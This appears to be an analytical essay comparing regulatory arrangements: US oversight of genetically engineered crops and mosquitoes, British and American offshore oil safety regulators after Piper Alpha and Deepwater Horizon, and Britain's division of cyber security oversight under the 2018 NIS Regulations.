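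It was reasonable to worry that the grass would become a weed, since it spreads readily and the herbicide normally used on it no longer works. An earlier Scotts grass with the same tolerance had escaped from trials in Oregon in 2003, and the company later paid a $500,000 penalty. USDA had a separate power over "noxious weeds", which Congress had broadened in 2000, but it declined to list bluegrass as one. Its weed rules also apply by species or variety and don't distinguish engineered plants from ordinary ones, so they are poorly suited to a problem caused by a single added trait.

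In April 2016 USDA gave a similar answer about a white button mushroom. Yinong Yang, a plant pathologist at Pennsylvania State University, had used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to delete a few letters of the mushroom's DNA so that it would brown more slowly. The mushroom contained no DNA from a pest or any other organism, so USDA did not regulate it. This probably did no harm, since a change that small could also arise by ordinary mutation. But as with the bluegrass, USDA did not have to ask what the change did.

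The rule can also cover a plant for a reason unrelated to its unusual trait. Mozza Foods has engineered a soybean to make three proteins from cow's milk, and in November 2026 APHIS invited comments on releasing it from regulation. APHIS regulates the soybean because of *Agrobacterium* and some short pieces of bacterial and viral DNA that make no protein. Many people would worry more that milk protein could get into ordinary soybeans and harm someone with an allergy. That risk is mainly a matter for FDA, which since 1992 has relied on developers to consult it voluntarily about most new crops.

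### What auditors found in the field

Under the plant-pest rule, a developer needs a permit for a riskier field trial, such as a trial of a crop that makes a medicine. Most other trials qualify for a quicker procedure called notification, which APHIS introduced in 1993. In 2004, notifications made up 930 of the 959 applications that APHIS approved.

USDA's Inspector General, who audits the department independently, examined this system in *Controls Over Issuance of Genetically Engineered Organism Release Permits* (2005). The auditors visited 91 of 1,020 trial sites, in 22 states, and compared what they saw with APHIS's files. They had to compile the list of sites themselves because APHIS did not track which trials developers had planted, and sometimes knew only the state and county. HSE had also begun without a full list of dangerous chemical sites, but regulations soon required firms to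 supply one, whereas APHIS still lacked a full list after almost twenty years of authorising trials.

When developers used notification, APHIS approved their trials without first reading their containment plans. It had publicly promised to inspect trials of pharmaceutical and industrial crops five times in the 2003 growing season, but it did not inspect every such site in the sample that often. Growers at two farms had stored large harvests of a pharmaceutical crop for over a year without APHIS's knowledge, including 1.4 tons at one farm.

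Every developer had to report the results of its trial, including any harm to other organisms. The records were worst for trials under permit, which APHIS considered riskier than those under notification. APHIS could not produce 11 of the 20 reports due for pharmaceutical and industrial crops, or 24 of the 43 due for other trials under permit. Developers who used notification had failed to submit 11 of 73 reports and sent another 28 late.

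The auditors found only 13 violations in the fields, at 11 of the 91 sites they visited. APHIS officials told them that even the agency's critics accepted that no trial had demonstrably damaged the environment. This is somewhat reassuring, but the missing reports were one of the main places where such damage would have appeared. APHIS had advertised an infraction rate of 1.6%, but this was a share of all authorisations, including those for trials that nobody planted. The auditors found violations at 12% of the sites they visited. The two rates measure different things, but the published one clearly made compliance look better than it was.

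Much of the trouble came from a division of work inside APHIS. Its biotechnology unit ran the programme, while inspectors from Plant Protection and Quarantine, the unit that deals with ordinary pests and diseases, made most of the visits. These inspectors did not carry out most of the inspections that the biotechnology unit requested. Biber's theory would predict this for a secondary duty that is hard to measure, although the audit cannot show whether competing work was the cause. The division also meant that staff with expertise in the hazard often did not make the visits.

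APHIS accepted 23 of the 28 recommendations, but progress was slow. A 1994 audit had already criticised its tracking of inspections. The USDA Office of Inspector General's later audit, *Controls over APHIS' Introduction of Genetically Engineered Organisms*, again concluded that APHIS needed to tighten its control.

In 2006, traces of LibertyLink, an unapproved herbicide-tolerant rice that had been in field trials years earlier, turned up in the commercial American crop. Nobody showed that it had made anyone ill, but importing countries restricted American rice, and Bayer, which owned LibertyLink, agreed in 2011 to pay farmers up to $750 million. Lost exports are not quite the sort of harm that a law on plant pests was meant to prevent. USDA's investigators never established how the rice had escaped.

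### A mosquito that moved from FDA to EPA

Dividing products by intended use works well when everyone agrees what a product is for. Oxitec, a British company, engineered male *Aedes aegypti* mosquitoes to carry a gene that kills their offspring before they mature. The species spreads dengue and Zika, but the males do not bite. Releasing enough of the engineered males should reduce the local population.

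Oxitec brought the mosquito to FDA in about 2011. FDA's veterinary centre took the case, reasoning that the added DNA was an animal drug because it changed how the animal's body worked. The centre usually asked whether a drug was safe for the animal that received it, whether people could safely eat the animal, and whether the drug worked. These questions were awkward to apply to a gene meant to kill mosquitoes. FDA also needed outside expertise on insects and disease, so it brought in reviewers from EPA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In August 2016, it concluded that a trial in the Florida Keys would have no significant effect on the environment. The county then voted in favour of the trial, but the neighbourhood Oxitec had chosen voted against it, and the trial did not go ahead there.

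In October 2017 FDA issued guidance that moved genetically engineered mosquitoes to EPA if a company sells them to reduce the number of mosquitoes, because that makes them pesticides. FDA keeps those that a company says prevent disease, so the same insect could go to either agency.

EPA's pesticide staff had experience assessing the effects of releasing substances and microbes outdoors to kill pests. They could also issue experimental permits that limited a trial's area and duration and required the results to be reported. EPA had just registered another company's mosquitoes, which carried a bacterium that prevents their eggs from hatching. Oxitec applied in 2019 with a newer strain of its engineered mosquito, received a permit for trials in May 2020, and began releases in the Florida Keys in 2021.

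FDA took about five years to clear a trial, and EPA took a little over one year. EPA's legal questions fitted the product better, which probably helped, but the two reviews aren't directly comparable. By 2019, Oxitec had more experience from trials abroad, and FDA had already worked through many of the issues. Critics also complained that EPA had not sent the application to an outside scientific panel, so some of the speed may have come from a lighter review.

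### The framework's record

Defenders of the framework can point to its speed. APHIS had a rule in force a year after the White House published its policy, and by 2005 it had approved trials at more than 49,300 sites. Companies dealt with agencies and procedures they mostly knew. The safety record is also good. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, reviewed engineered crops in 2016 and found no substantiated evidence that foods made from them were less safe than other foods. A new agency might have done no better, and Congress might have taken years to create one.

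However, the record mostly concerns a few familiar crops with a few traits, chiefly herbicide tolerance and insect resistance. Success with those crops is rather weak evidence about engineered grasses, forest trees or mosquitoes.

The White House's *Improving Transparency and Ensuring Continued Safety in Biotechnology* (2015) maintained that the system protected health and the environment effectively, but conceded that the public might have difficulty understanding it. The White House's *Building on 30 Years of Experience to Prepare for the Future* (2016) added that small companies in particular found the system challenging. It also described an effort to have the three agencies clarify who did what, even though the main purpose of the policy adopted thirty years earlier had been to settle jurisdiction.

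As part of the same effort, the agencies asked the National Academies what products to expect over the next five to ten years and whether they were ready for them. The study, *Preparing for Future Products of Biotechnology* (2017), predicted many more products, of many more kinds, from a wider range of developers. It warned that these products could overwhelm the agencies' staff and expertise, and that some might fall into gaps between statutes or come under bodies with little experience of biotechnology.

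The committee recommended improving the existing agencies rather than creating a single new one. They would build up their scientific expertise, look ahead for new kinds of product, and give developers one point of entry to the whole system. They would also match the depth of each review to how familiar and complex the product was. A small change to a well-known crop would get a quick review, which would free specialists for organisms unlike anything the agencies had seen. This approach would use scarce hazard expertise much more sensibly than a rule that depends on whether a developer used *Agrobacterium*, but the agencies could adopt it only as far as their statutes allowed.

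### Twenty years of trying to replace the rule

USDA had long known about the weakness in its rule. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Summary Judgment* (2024) recounts the attempts to fix it. In 2004 APHIS announced that it might use its power over noxious weeds as well as plant pests. It proposed a rule in 2008, received more than 88,000 comments, and withdrew the proposal in 2015. It proposed another rule in January 2017, warning that some potentially harmful plants "may entirely escape regulation". It received only 203 comments this time, but withdrew the proposal that November, citing concerns about innovation and regulatory uncertainty.

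In May 2020 APHIS finally completed a new rule, known as SECURE. The agency would now look at a plant's new trait and how that trait worked, whatever method the developer had used. The rule did not cover noxious weeds, and it exempted plants that conventional breeding could have produced, as well as combinations of plant and trait that APHIS had already found to pose no pest risk.

Farming and environmental groups sued, and the court struck the rule down on 2 December 2024. APHIS had argued for more than a decade that its existing weed rules were inadequate for engineered plants, and the judge faulted it for dropping that position without addressing its own concerns. The agency had also justified the exemption for conventional breeding with a 1989 scientific report, while ignoring a 2002 study that found no scientific justification for assuming that all conventionally bred crops carried acceptable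 risks. The judge did not hold that APHIS had to use its weed power, because Congress had left that to the agency's discretion.

The court did accept the exemption for known combinations of plant and trait. For that exemption, APHIS had acknowledged the contrary evidence and used thirty years of its own risk assessments to explain why it disagreed. A judge can therefore give considerable weight to expertise an agency has gained through its own work, but only if officials explain their reasoning when they make the rule.

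The ruling gave the plaintiffs only part of the stricter oversight they had wanted. It restored the old rule, which required permits or notifications for many plants that SECURE had exempted. But it also restored the gap the bluegrass had passed through, and the old rule addresses weeds no more than SECURE did. The ruling was not retroactive. More than 200 crops had already gone through the SECURE process, according to the American Society of Plant Biologists' *Policy Update*, and those decisions stand.

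APHIS has since narrowed its view of its own role. In July 2025 it announced that once it finds that an organism is not a plant pest, it has no power to consider other environmental effects. It also said that, for petitions to deregulate organisms, it would stop preparing reviews under the National Environmental Policy Act, the law that had led many agencies to hire biologists. Mondaq's *USDA Deregulates American Chestnut Genetically Engineered For Enhanced Blight Tolerance* describes APHIS's decision in August 2026 to deregulate an American chestnut tree that scientists in New York had engineered to tolerate a fungus. The legal test was whether the tree posed a greater plant-pest risk than an unmodified one. People hope to restore the species to eastern forests, where the tree's wider ecological effects will matter at least as much as its plant-pest risk.

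USDA's *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026) raised the possibility of a larger change. The department reported that decades of reviews had not revealed a distinct set of risks from engineered plants and microbes, and it asked the public whether APHIS should keep treating them separately or regulate them under its ordinary rules for plant pests. Because most crops are not plant pests, the second option could leave APHIS with little authority over most engineered crops.

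The Weed Science Society of America's *Request for information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026), its reply to the department, recommends keeping the separate rules unless Plant Protection and Quarantine first develops a transparent, scientific framework comparable to the biotechnology unit's. The 2005 audit found that Plant Protection and Quarantine's inspectors had missed most of the visits the biotechnology unit requested.

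## Offshore oil: from the energy ministry to the general safety regulator

Until 1991, the safety inspectors for Britain's North Sea oil platforms knew the industry well, but they worked for the Department of Energy, which wanted the oil brought ashore. In 1980 an official committee decided that keeping their expertise in the ministry mattered more than avoiding a conflict of interest. Ten years later, after 167 people had died on the Piper Alpha platform, a judge recommended giving the work to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which had little experience of offshore oil production.

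### Why the energy ministry kept the duty in 1980

Offshore safety law in Britain began after the drilling rig *Sea Gem* collapsed in 1965 and killed 13 men. The inquiry led to an Act of 1971, which put a manager in charge of safety on every installation, with powers like those of a ship's master. The officials who already licensed the oil companies took on the job of enforcing the Act, and they became part of the Department of Energy when the government created it in 1974. The general safety law of that year later applied offshore too, but HSE had the ministry's inspectors enforce it on its behalf.

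By 1978 three public bodies shared responsibility for offshore safety under three Acts. The government asked J. H. Burgoyne, a professor of industrial safety, to lead a committee to review the ministry's regulations. Its members included two consultants to the oil industry, the managing director of Lloyd's Register of Shipping and two trade union officials. The committee found that divided responsibility delayed new rules and led to some that overlapped or conflicted. All the members wanted one body in charge. The majority chose the Department of Energy's petroleum engineering division, but the union officials, Lyons and Miller, wrote a note of dissent in favour of the Health and Safety Executive.

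The government followed the majority. The energy minister, Hamish Gray, gave the Commons its reasons (Hansard, 1980). A platform packs equipment at very high pressure into a small space, in some of the world's worst seas, and its crew live on top of it. Inspectors needed an intimate knowledge of this work, which no other part of government had. They also needed constant access to geologists and reservoir engineers. The ministry had to keep these scarce specialists because they also advised on developing oilfields.

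The strongest argument against the transfer concerned geologists. Inspectors can change employer fairly easily, but a blowout (an uncontrolled escape of oil or gas from a well) depends on underground pressures, and the geologists who estimated those pressures would have stayed at the energy ministry. The Labour MP Tam Dalyell replied that they could advise a safety body in another department just as well.

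The dissenters argued that a ministry sponsoring an industry should not also be responsible for its safety. David Owen, who led for the opposition, pointed out that Britain's nuclear inspectors had moved to HSE without losing their expertise. He said inspectors in the Department of Energy also had to help get as much oil ashore as possible, and safety might come second. He quoted Shell's evidence that the inspectorate had "grown up with the offshore industry". Shell had meant this as praise, but Owen thought such closeness would make inspectors reluctant to impose costs.

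Norway had moved offshore safety from its energy ministry to its labour ministry at the end of 1978. One company that worked in both countries told the committee that the Norwegian inspectors were much tougher. The majority's impression was that Norway's regulations were more detailed, and "more rigidly and less knowledgeably enforced". That impression may have come largely from companies that disliked the cost, but a government does risk this outcome when it puts independence before sector expertise.

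The final arrangement was a compromise in which the ministry's division enforced the law but reported through HSE's management board to the Health and Safety Commission, which advised the energy secretary on policy. Four experienced HSE inspectors joined the division in February 1981, according to Hansard (1981). Owen called the scheme "a dog's breakfast". Under it, the general safety bodies had a formal part in offshore policy for the seven years before Piper Alpha, so the ministry was not solely responsible for what followed.

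### What Piper Alpha revealed about inspection

On 6 July 1988 gas exploded on Piper Alpha, a platform operated by the American company Occidental, and the fires that followed destroyed the platform. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, found that the underlying causes were failures of communication and weak management. One example was the failure of the permit-to-work system, the paperwork that should tell workers which equipment is out of use for maintenance. The same system had failed before a fatal accident on the platform in 1987. The ministry had investigated that death, and a court had fined Occidental.

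An inspector last visited in June 1988, shortly before the disaster, partly to follow up the 1987 death. He reported that the company appeared to have learned its lessons. Cullen judged the inspections of June 1987 and June 1988 superficial. Oil & Gas Journal (1990) quotes his finding that they missed "a number of clear cut and readily ascertainable deficiencies".

The inspectorate was short of staff. Hansard (1988) gives the official figures, and the last column adds the share of posts that were vacant.

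| Date | Inspectors in post | Vacancies | Share vacant |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| June 1980 | 25 | 3 | 11% |
| July 1981 | 31 | 2 | 6% |
| March 1982 | 32 | 3 | 9% |
| October 1985 | 27 | 6 | 18% |
| March 1987 | 36 | 8 | 18% |
| July 1988 | 37 | 9 | 20% |
| November 1988 | 39 | 7 | 15% |

Frank Dobson, Labour's energy spokesman, said in the debate on Cullen's report that the ministry had only eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations, or one for every 27 (Hansard, 1990). That is compatible with a total of 37 inspectors if most of them spent much of their time on other work. The ministry also sent inspectors from different disciplines to each installation and made no inspector responsible for a particular installation, so it may have had nobody who knew Piper Alpha as a whole.

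Ministers blamed the shortage of inspectors on competition for specialists and said they had raised inspectors' pay by 23%. Cullen agreed that persistent undermanning had made inspections less effective, but his main criticism was that this type of inspection might not be able to assess how well an operator managed safety. An inspector on a brief visit could find a faulty valve but would struggle to tell whether one shift reliably warned the next that a pump was unsafe to start. More inspectors doing the same work would not have solved this. The ministry's staff had the sector expertise that Gray had praised, but they lacked a method for judging how well a company controlled its own hazards.

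### Why Cullen chose HSE

Cullen's report, published in November 1990, made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted them all. Cullen recommended a single regulator for offshore safety. Each operator would have to write a safety case for its installation, and the regulator would decide whether to accept it. New rules would mostly set goals and let operators choose how to meet them.

He chose HSE mainly because it suited this new system. HSE had been assessing safety reports from chemical plants since the mid-1980s under Britain's version of the Seveso Directive, and it had experience examining how firms managed safety. Ministers added that HSE had developed a good deal since Burgoyne's committee considered it in 1980.

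HSE's inexperience offshore was an obvious objection. Cullen answered it by recommending a specialist inspectorate with adequate resources, and the government decided to transfer the ministry's inspectors to HSE. Offshore work might also receive too little attention in an organisation responsible for almost every workplace in the country, so Cullen wanted a separate division whose chief executive would answer directly to the head of HSE and sit on its senior management board. The choice was close, and he recommended HSE only "on balance".

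Cullen did not endorse the dissenters' 1980 argument and found no evidence that the Department of Energy had put production before safety. In March 1991 the junior energy minister Colin Moynihan told MPs that Cullen had proposed the transfer for organisational reasons, not to secure independence. Moynihan added that Cullen would never have sent the same inspectors to HSE if he had doubted their commitment to safety (Hansard, 1991).

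This is a stronger defence of the inspectors than of the ministry. Owen had objected to the demands their employer made on them and had never accused them of bad faith. The same people may behave differently under an employer with other priorities. Years of unfilled posts fit Biber's theory of how agencies come to neglect hard-to-measure duties, but they fit a shortage of petroleum engineers equally well. The later history cannot settle the matter, because the government changed the inspectors' employer, budget, numbers and method of work at about the same time.

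### Transferred staff, new recruits and safety cases

HSE gained expertise in offshore oil mainly by taking over the people who had it. On 1 April 1991, the Department of Energy's offshore safety staff, and some from the Department of Transport, became the core of HSE's new Offshore Safety Division. Its first head, Tony Barrell, knew how a regulator examines a safety report because he had worked in HSE's unit for assessing chemical plants. He had joined the Department of Energy some months earlier to run the division before it moved to HSE.

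Barrell (1992) reported in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* that the division began with about 100 staff and had 226 a year later, including 108 inspectors, with a target of about 400 by April 1994. After the disaster, the government planned to increase the division's budget from £13 million in 1990/91 to £35 million in 1994/95. The ministry never had these resources, so it is difficult to say whether it would have done as badly with them.

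The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations, made in November 1992, took effect in May 1993. They required more than the rules for chemical plants, under which a firm's report had only to give certain information. An offshore company had to demonstrate that its arrangements were adequate and obtain HSE's formal acceptance. Some companies objected to HSE having the power to accept or reject their cases. Barrell replied that it made no sense to demand a demonstration of safety and then not say whether it had succeeded. He also thought that offshore workers needed the extra assurance because they could not easily escape an accident.

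To write a safety case, a company had to identify every hazard that could cause a major accident, estimate the risks, and show that it had reduced them as far as was reasonably practicable. It also had to show how it managed and audited safety, where the crew could shelter from fire and smoke, and how they would escape.

Companies often used numerical estimates of risk. If engineers expect a serious gas explosion once in 1,000 years and think it would kill 50 people, it adds 50 ÷ 1,000 = 0.05 expected deaths a year to the platform's "potential loss of life", which is the total for all possible accidents. A new fire wall that would reduce the deaths from the explosion to 10 would prevent 0.04 expected deaths a year, or one every 25 years. The company must build the wall unless it can show that the cost and trouble are out of all proportion to that benefit. Companies using this method have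 to state their assumptions, but the result is unreliable if the estimated frequency of explosions is wrong, and Barrell warned against using the method mechanically or in place of engineering judgement.

### What the first years can and cannot prove

HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) reports that companies submitted 216 safety cases for existing installations by the deadline of 30 November 1993. HSE then had two years to assess them, because from 30 November 1995 it would be illegal to operate an installation without an accepted case. HSE planned to complete 118 assessments by the end of March 1995, but by then it had completed only 92 and formally accepted 89 cases. It had averaged fewer than six assessments a month and would need to complete more than 15 a month to finish in time. HSE met the deadline, but the backlog shows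 that even a well-funded regulator can struggle when every firm submits its first safety case at once.

When assessors had a concern, they sent the company a formal note. By March 1995 they had sent 13 about problems that had to be resolved before HSE could accept a case, and 575 about problems that might prevent acceptance. HSE analysed the notes on a limited number of cases and found that about 10% had led to tangible improvements in safety. The rest produced clearer explanations or further information. Some improvements were large, costing up to £8 million. The owner of one drilling rig withdrew its case after HSE questioned whether the risks were tolerable, and stopped offering the rig for work in Britain. Companies had probably made other changes before submitting their cases, because they knew HSE would examine them.

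About 45% of the notes in the sample concerned engineering, 40% risk analysis, and only 15% safety management. The last figure is a little surprising, since Cullen had blamed management above all. Perhaps companies had already improved their management, or perhaps assessors found it easier to challenge a valve or a calculation on paper. HSE also treated the number of accepted cases as a main measure of progress and made assessment the division's highest priority. That was sensible with a legal deadline approaching, but acceptances are much easier to count than the quality of offshore inspections is to measure, so the bias that Biber describes could arise even inside a dedicated safety division.

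HSE's evidence on risk was encouraging but weak. It added up the companies' estimates from 13 safety cases that had enough data. By those estimates, planned improvements would reduce expected deaths on the installations from 4 a year to 1.19, a fall of about 70%. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction. The figures were predictions rather than accident counts, and HSE acknowledged that other laws and the industry's own response to Piper Alpha had probably contributed to the reduction. The companies had spent or committed about £1.2 to £1.4 billion on the regulations by the end of 1995.

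Researchers from the University of Aberdeen surveyed 1,102 offshore workers for the same evaluation. About 72% felt more confident that someone was managing the risks because every installation would need an accepted safety case. But more than one in five believed that HSE wrote the cases, so some of this confidence may have rested on a misunderstanding.

Independent critics were much less impressed. For *Power, Ideology and the Regulation of Safety*, Whyte (1999) interviewed workers, managers and inspectors, and studied a cost-cutting campaign that the industry began in 1993. He concluded that the new system had failed to protect workers and that HSE had let the system gradually deteriorate. His interviews are useful evidence of what people offshore experienced, but they cannot show whether the work had become more dangerous than it was under the ministry. Whyte wrote from an openly Marxist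 standpoint, and HSE was evaluating its own programme, so readers should probably discount both accounts a little.

For the early years, accident figures cannot show which of them is right. Charles Woolfson, another critic, put the industry's death toll at 400 over 25 years, including the 167 on Piper Alpha. The other deaths average about nine a year. At that rate, chance alone would put the toll below six or above twelve in roughly one year in four, so a single good year is very weak evidence of improved safety.

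Disasters are rarer still. If safety had not improved and a disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha happened every 20 years on average, there would still be a 78% chance of five years without one. No comparable explosion has happened on a British platform in the 35 years since the transfer. The chance of that is about 17% on the same assumption, so the longer record is better evidence of improvement, though not strong evidence. It also doesn't show how much of the effect came from HSE, from newer equipment, or from the industry shrinking as its fields ran down.

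Cullen had wanted a separate division, but HSE later absorbed it into a wider Energy Division. A lawyer at Pinsent Masons questioned whether the new division could maintain the same level of offshore expertise.

### The American Minerals Management Service

The United States combined even more duties in one body, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), which the Interior Department created in 1982 to lease the seabed, collect royalties on oil and gas, and police safety. On 20 April 2010 a blowout destroyed the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and releasing about 4.9 million barrels of oil.

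Ken Salazar, the Interior Secretary, decided within a month to break up MMS. He blamed its "three distinct and conflicting missions", according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011). By October 2011 the department had split those missions among three bodies. The Office of Natural Resources Revenue collected royalties, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) handled leasing, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) policed safety.

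The presidential commission on the disaster reported in January 2011, eight months after Salazar's decision. It blamed the companies' management for the blowout but also concluded that the government's interest in revenue from drilling had weakened oversight. MMS had too few inspectors, with too little training, as companies moved into deeper and more dangerous water. In the Gulf it had about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 facilities. The commission wanted a safety authority whose director would serve a fixed term and be protected from political pressure. Salazar's reorganisation only partly achieved this, because BSEE remained an ordinary bureau of the department.

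Carrigan (2017), in *Structured to Fail?*, disputes that combined duties were the main cause. His earlier statistical work seemed to support that explanation, but he argues that separating duties can do more harm than good when the work is closely connected. An office that leases a stretch of seabed needs to know whether anyone can drill there safely, and two agencies may share that knowledge badly. MMS had also kept its revenue staff largely apart from its inspectors. The revenue programme had its own associate director and operated mainly from Colorado, so royalty collectors did not monitor the inspectors' work.

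Carrigan also emphasises that presidents and members of Congress had long wanted more offshore drilling, and that a separate safety bureau would have depended on the same politicians for its budget. *Why Agencies Fail* similarly argues that when MMS hurried permits through, it was doing what members of Congress from the Gulf states expected.

This is a good answer to the claim that collecting royalties corrupted safety inspection. It is less convincing about leasing, because the same MMS programme, often in the same Gulf offices, both leased the seabed and regulated drilling. A conflict can also arise when one director divides money and attention between duties, even if the staff who carry them out never meet. And if politicians do favour production, the director of a separate safety bureau can at least complain publicly about a small budget. The commission and Carrigan disagree mainly about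 whether a different structure would have prevented the shortage of inspectors.

### Opposite choices in Europe and Washington

The European Union's *Directive 2013/30/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013), on offshore safety, requires governments to keep the competent authority's safety work independent of licensing, revenue and the economic development of oil and gas. A country with fewer than six normally manned installations can be exempted from this requirement. An annex also requires governments to pay for enough specialist expertise, which the authority may employ directly or obtain from outside. If it relies on outsiders, it must give them written guidance and keep full responsibility for the decisions.

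The directive covered pollution as well as safety, so Britain formed a joint authority from HSE and the energy ministry's environmental regulator. HSE's *OMAR* describes the current version, which still operates now that Britain has left the European Union. The energy ministry therefore once again has a formal role in preventing offshore accidents, but a separate public body now licenses companies to look for oil.

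The United States has partly reversed its separation. On 10 July 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed an order that combined BOEM and BSEE into a new Marine Minerals Administration. In the order, the Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, he argued that the two bureaus duplicated management and support services, and that the main causes of Deepwater Horizon were company failures, not the structure of MMS. Royalty collection stays separate. Democrats and environmentalists object that the merger undoes important reforms (Stevenson 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*).

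The merger puts leasing and safety under a single director again. Carrigan's evidence about Colorado supports this combination least, although his argument about coordination favours it. The department points out that the stricter rules on well control and safety management introduced since 2010 remain in force, and that its staff carry out more than 12,000 inspections a year on nearly 1,300 structures. The visits to Piper Alpha showed that such figures are hard to interpret without knowing what each inspection covers. The order gives the new director nine months to decide how the body is organised, including who has authority over safety enforcement, and a year to report on improvements to the inspection programme.

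## Cyber security and online harm in Britain: many existing regulators, or one

In 2018 Britain divided oversight of the cyber security of its essential services among twelve authorities, most of which already dealt with the industries concerned. In 2020 it gave oversight of online harm, such as child abuse images and content that encourages suicide, to a single body, the communications regulator Ofcom. The government had transferred an existing inspectorate for offshore oil, but neither of these hazards had one to transfer.

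### Why the 2018 regulations named twelve authorities

The Network and Information Systems Regulations implemented a 2016 European directive and took effect on 10 May 2018. They cover operators of essential services in energy, transport, drinking water, health and digital infrastructure. They also cover three kinds of digital service: cloud computing, online marketplaces and search engines. An organisation above a size threshold must take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to protect the computer systems its service depends on, and must report serious incidents within 72 hours. The government left out banks because their regulators already had equivalent rules.

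A schedule to *The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018* names an authority for each industry. The energy secretary and the energy regulator, Ofgem, jointly oversee electricity, and the transport secretary and the Civil Aviation Authority jointly oversee aviation. The Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, oversees digital services. The exception is Northern Ireland, where the finance department oversees electricity, oil, gas, railways, roads, hospitals and drinking water.

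Most EU countries named a single authority. The British government preferred several because they already had relationships with firms and expertise in their sectors. That expertise matters because an attack on a waterworks causes harm through pumps and chemical dosing, and a water inspector knows which of them people can safely do without for a day. A single cyber authority would have had to learn the equivalent for every industry.

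The authorities had much less hazard expertise. Few of their staff knew how attackers break into a network or how to judge whether one is well defended. Several were government departments with little experience of inspection.

### The technical adviser and its framework

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, had the expertise on the hazard. The regulations gave it the formal roles of helping organisations respond to incidents and acting as Britain's point of contact with other countries. It also advises the authorities and operators on technical matters, but it has no power to enforce the regulations. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Post-Implementation Review of the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018* (2020) states that the authorities alone are responsible for regulatory decisions.

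This separation benefits the centre because a company under attack can ask it for help without going to the body that might later fine the company. The disadvantage is that the company can also decide not to contact the centre, since the law requires an operator to report a serious incident only to its authority.

The centre could not send a specialist to every power station and hospital, so it wrote down what a specialist would look for. It built the Cyber Assessment Framework on 14 principles of good cyber security. The framework divides each principle into more specific outcomes and lists signs that an organisation has or has not achieved them. Because it describes results rather than prescribing particular products or settings, the same text can apply to a railway and a hospital.

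One of its outcomes concerns backups. Suppose that a water company wants to know whether it could recover from ransomware, malicious software that makes data unusable until the victim pays. The assessment would go roughly as follows:

1. The company identifies the systems its water supply depends on, such as the computers that control its pumps.
2. It compares its backups with the framework's signs. Backups that are incomplete, or too infrequent to restore the service in a suitable time, are signs of failure. Backups that are comprehensive, automatic, tested and stored securely at another site are signs of success.
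3. It rates the outcome as achieved, partially achieved or not achieved. A single sign of failure is enough for "not achieved", while "achieved" requires every sign of success.
4. The authority compares the rating with the target it has set for the industry. It can ask for evidence, such as the record of the last time the company restored its control system from a backup.
5. If the company falls short, it writes an improvement plan, and the authority follows its progress.

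If that last test took four days and the company's reservoirs hold two days' supply, the company has failed. An inspector can judge this soundly without being a cyber specialist, because the framework's only criterion here is whether recovery would be fast enough, and the inspector knows that four days is too long. It is harder to judge whether an attacker already inside the network could have reached the backups too. The framework can prompt an inspector to ask, but somebody with technical knowledge has to evaluate the answer.

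By 2022, ten of the twelve authorities were using the framework. The health department in England and the Scottish government used other tools. Among operators who answered the government's surveys, 71% were using it in the 2020 review and 84% in the 2022 review. Nearly all users in the later survey found it at least moderately useful, but only 7% found it extremely useful. Some wanted it to be less specific and others wanted more detail for their own sector, which is probably unavoidable for a framework that covers every industry.

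### What the government's reviews found

The culture department, which coordinated the policy, reviewed the regulations in 2020 and again in 2022, surveying regulated organisations online and asking the authorities for written reports. In 2020 it received 138 survey replies, a response rate of 23%. For the second review, the UK government's *Second Post Implementation Review of the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018*, it received only 82, or 14%. The organisations that replied may have been the more conscientious ones, and they received the survey through their own regulators, although only the department's reviewers could see individual answers. The Regulatory Policy Committee, which checks the evidence behind such reviews, still rated the second one fit for purpose in its *Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018* (2022).

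The surveys suggest that the regulations made organisations pay more attention to cyber security. In 2022, 79% of operators said they had introduced or strengthened policies because of them, and 71% reported more support from their boards. At least 61 operators had improvement plans. The department pointed out that only 33% of British businesses in another survey had a formal cyber security policy, but this comparison is weak because 65 of the 68 operators in its own survey were large organisations. Most operators had already been improving their security before 2018. The authorities thought progress would have continued without the regulations, but more slowly.

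The second review was much less positive about the authorities' resources. Five of them said they didn't have the right tools, citing limited legal powers and shortages of staff and training. Some lacked the skills to apply the framework across their sector, and some had trouble recruiting and keeping specialists. The table gives the annual costs they reported, rounded and in 2016 prices, as a rough indication of how much work they were doing.

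| Authority | Main responsibility | Annual cost |
|---|---|---:|
| Energy department and Ofgem | Energy in Great Britain | £1,410,000 |
| Department for Transport | Shipping, roads and railways | £765,000 |
| Information Commissioner | Digital services | £692,000 |
| Welsh Government | Health and water in Wales | £415,000 |
| Scottish authorities | Health and water in Scotland | £273,000 |
| Civil Aviation Authority | Aviation | £266,000 |
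| Environment department and Drinking Water Inspectorate | Water in England | £195,000 |
| Northern Ireland finance department | Most sectors in Northern Ireland | £160,000 |
| Ofcom | Digital infrastructure | £91,000 |
| Department of Health and Social Care | Health in England | £40,000 |

The total is about £4.3 million a year for some 600 organisations. The health department's £40,000 would barely have paid for one experienced specialist, even though ransomware had forced English hospitals to cancel more than 19,000 appointments in 2017. That figure probably leaves out other cyber security work in the health service, and the authorities may not have counted their costs in the same way. Still, there is no obvious reason why Wales would need ten times as much as the English health department. Many of these figures fit Biber's theory of neglected duties.

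Some authorities also did not know whom they were meant to regulate. The Information Commissioner had 169 digital services on the register but estimated that up to 1,200 might qualify. More than half of the digital services that answered the survey had found it hard to tell whether the regulations applied to them. The culture department kept no list of the regulated companies. HSE had solved this problem for chemical plants by using thresholds, but a firm can measure how much butane it holds more easily than it can decide whether it provides a "cloud computing service".

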